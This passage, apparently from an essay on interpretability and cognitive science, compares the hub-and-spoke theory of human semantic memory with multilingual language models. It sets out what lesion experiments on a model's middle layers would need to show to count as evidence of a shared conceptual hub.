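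None of this tests anchoring in people. An Arabic speaker who learned Hebrew late might understand a Hebrew word by first recalling its Arabic translation. That would be a closer parallel to a model's English-like middle layers than anything in the hub-and-spoke theory. To test this, researchers would have to check whether, before the learner reaches the meaning, their brain activity resembles the response to the Arabic word.

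### What a lesion test would need to show

Semantic dementia suggests a way to test whether a language model has a hub, by disabling part of its middle layers and measuring which abilities are lost. But general damage would be weaker evidence of a hub in a model than in a patient. All of a language model's processing passes through its middle layers, so disrupting them could harm every language and data type even if each had its own separate representations. In the brain, many abilities don't depend on the anterior temporal lobes, so a loss of knowledge across all senses when they are damaged is more informative.

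A convincing result would therefore have to show selective damage. If a lesion to the proposed hub removes a model's concept of a zebra, the model should fail on zebras in English, in Chinese and in pictures, perhaps calling them horses, but still be able to copy nonsense words and write grammatical sentences. It should lose rare and specific concepts before common and general ones, and mostly the same concepts in every data type. Equally severe lesions elsewhere should not have this effect, and damage to the proposed spokes should mainly affect one language or data type.

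The test must also distinguish lost knowledge from trouble using it. People with semantic aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, still have much of their knowledge but can't reliably select what a task requires. Lambon Ralph and colleagues report that when these patients can't name a picture of a tiger, they often find the word if they hear the sound "t", and often say "lion" if they hear "l". Neither sound helps patients with semantic dementia.

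Jackson and colleagues reproduced a related difference in their best network. They removed connections to, from and within the hub in some simulations and added noise to the control units in others, then compared cases with the same total number of errors. Hub damage more often produced wrong features of the kind the task required, such as the wrong colour when the task was to give a colour. Control damage more often produced features irrelevant to the task. Researchers could run the same comparison on a language model and also give it the first letters of the answer. If the letters restored the right answer, the damage probably hadn't removed the knowledge.

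Existing experiments cover only parts of this test. Feucht and colleagues came close when they removed concept heads, because the effects were selective, but they didn't check whether the model lost the same concepts in every language. Disabling Chen and colleagues' shared neurons caused damage too general to identify a hub. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* compares lesioned models with brain recordings to separate the part of the match between model and brain that languages share from the part specific to each language. That can show which parts of a model help predict brain activity, but a model could predict it well without losing concepts the way patients do when damaged.
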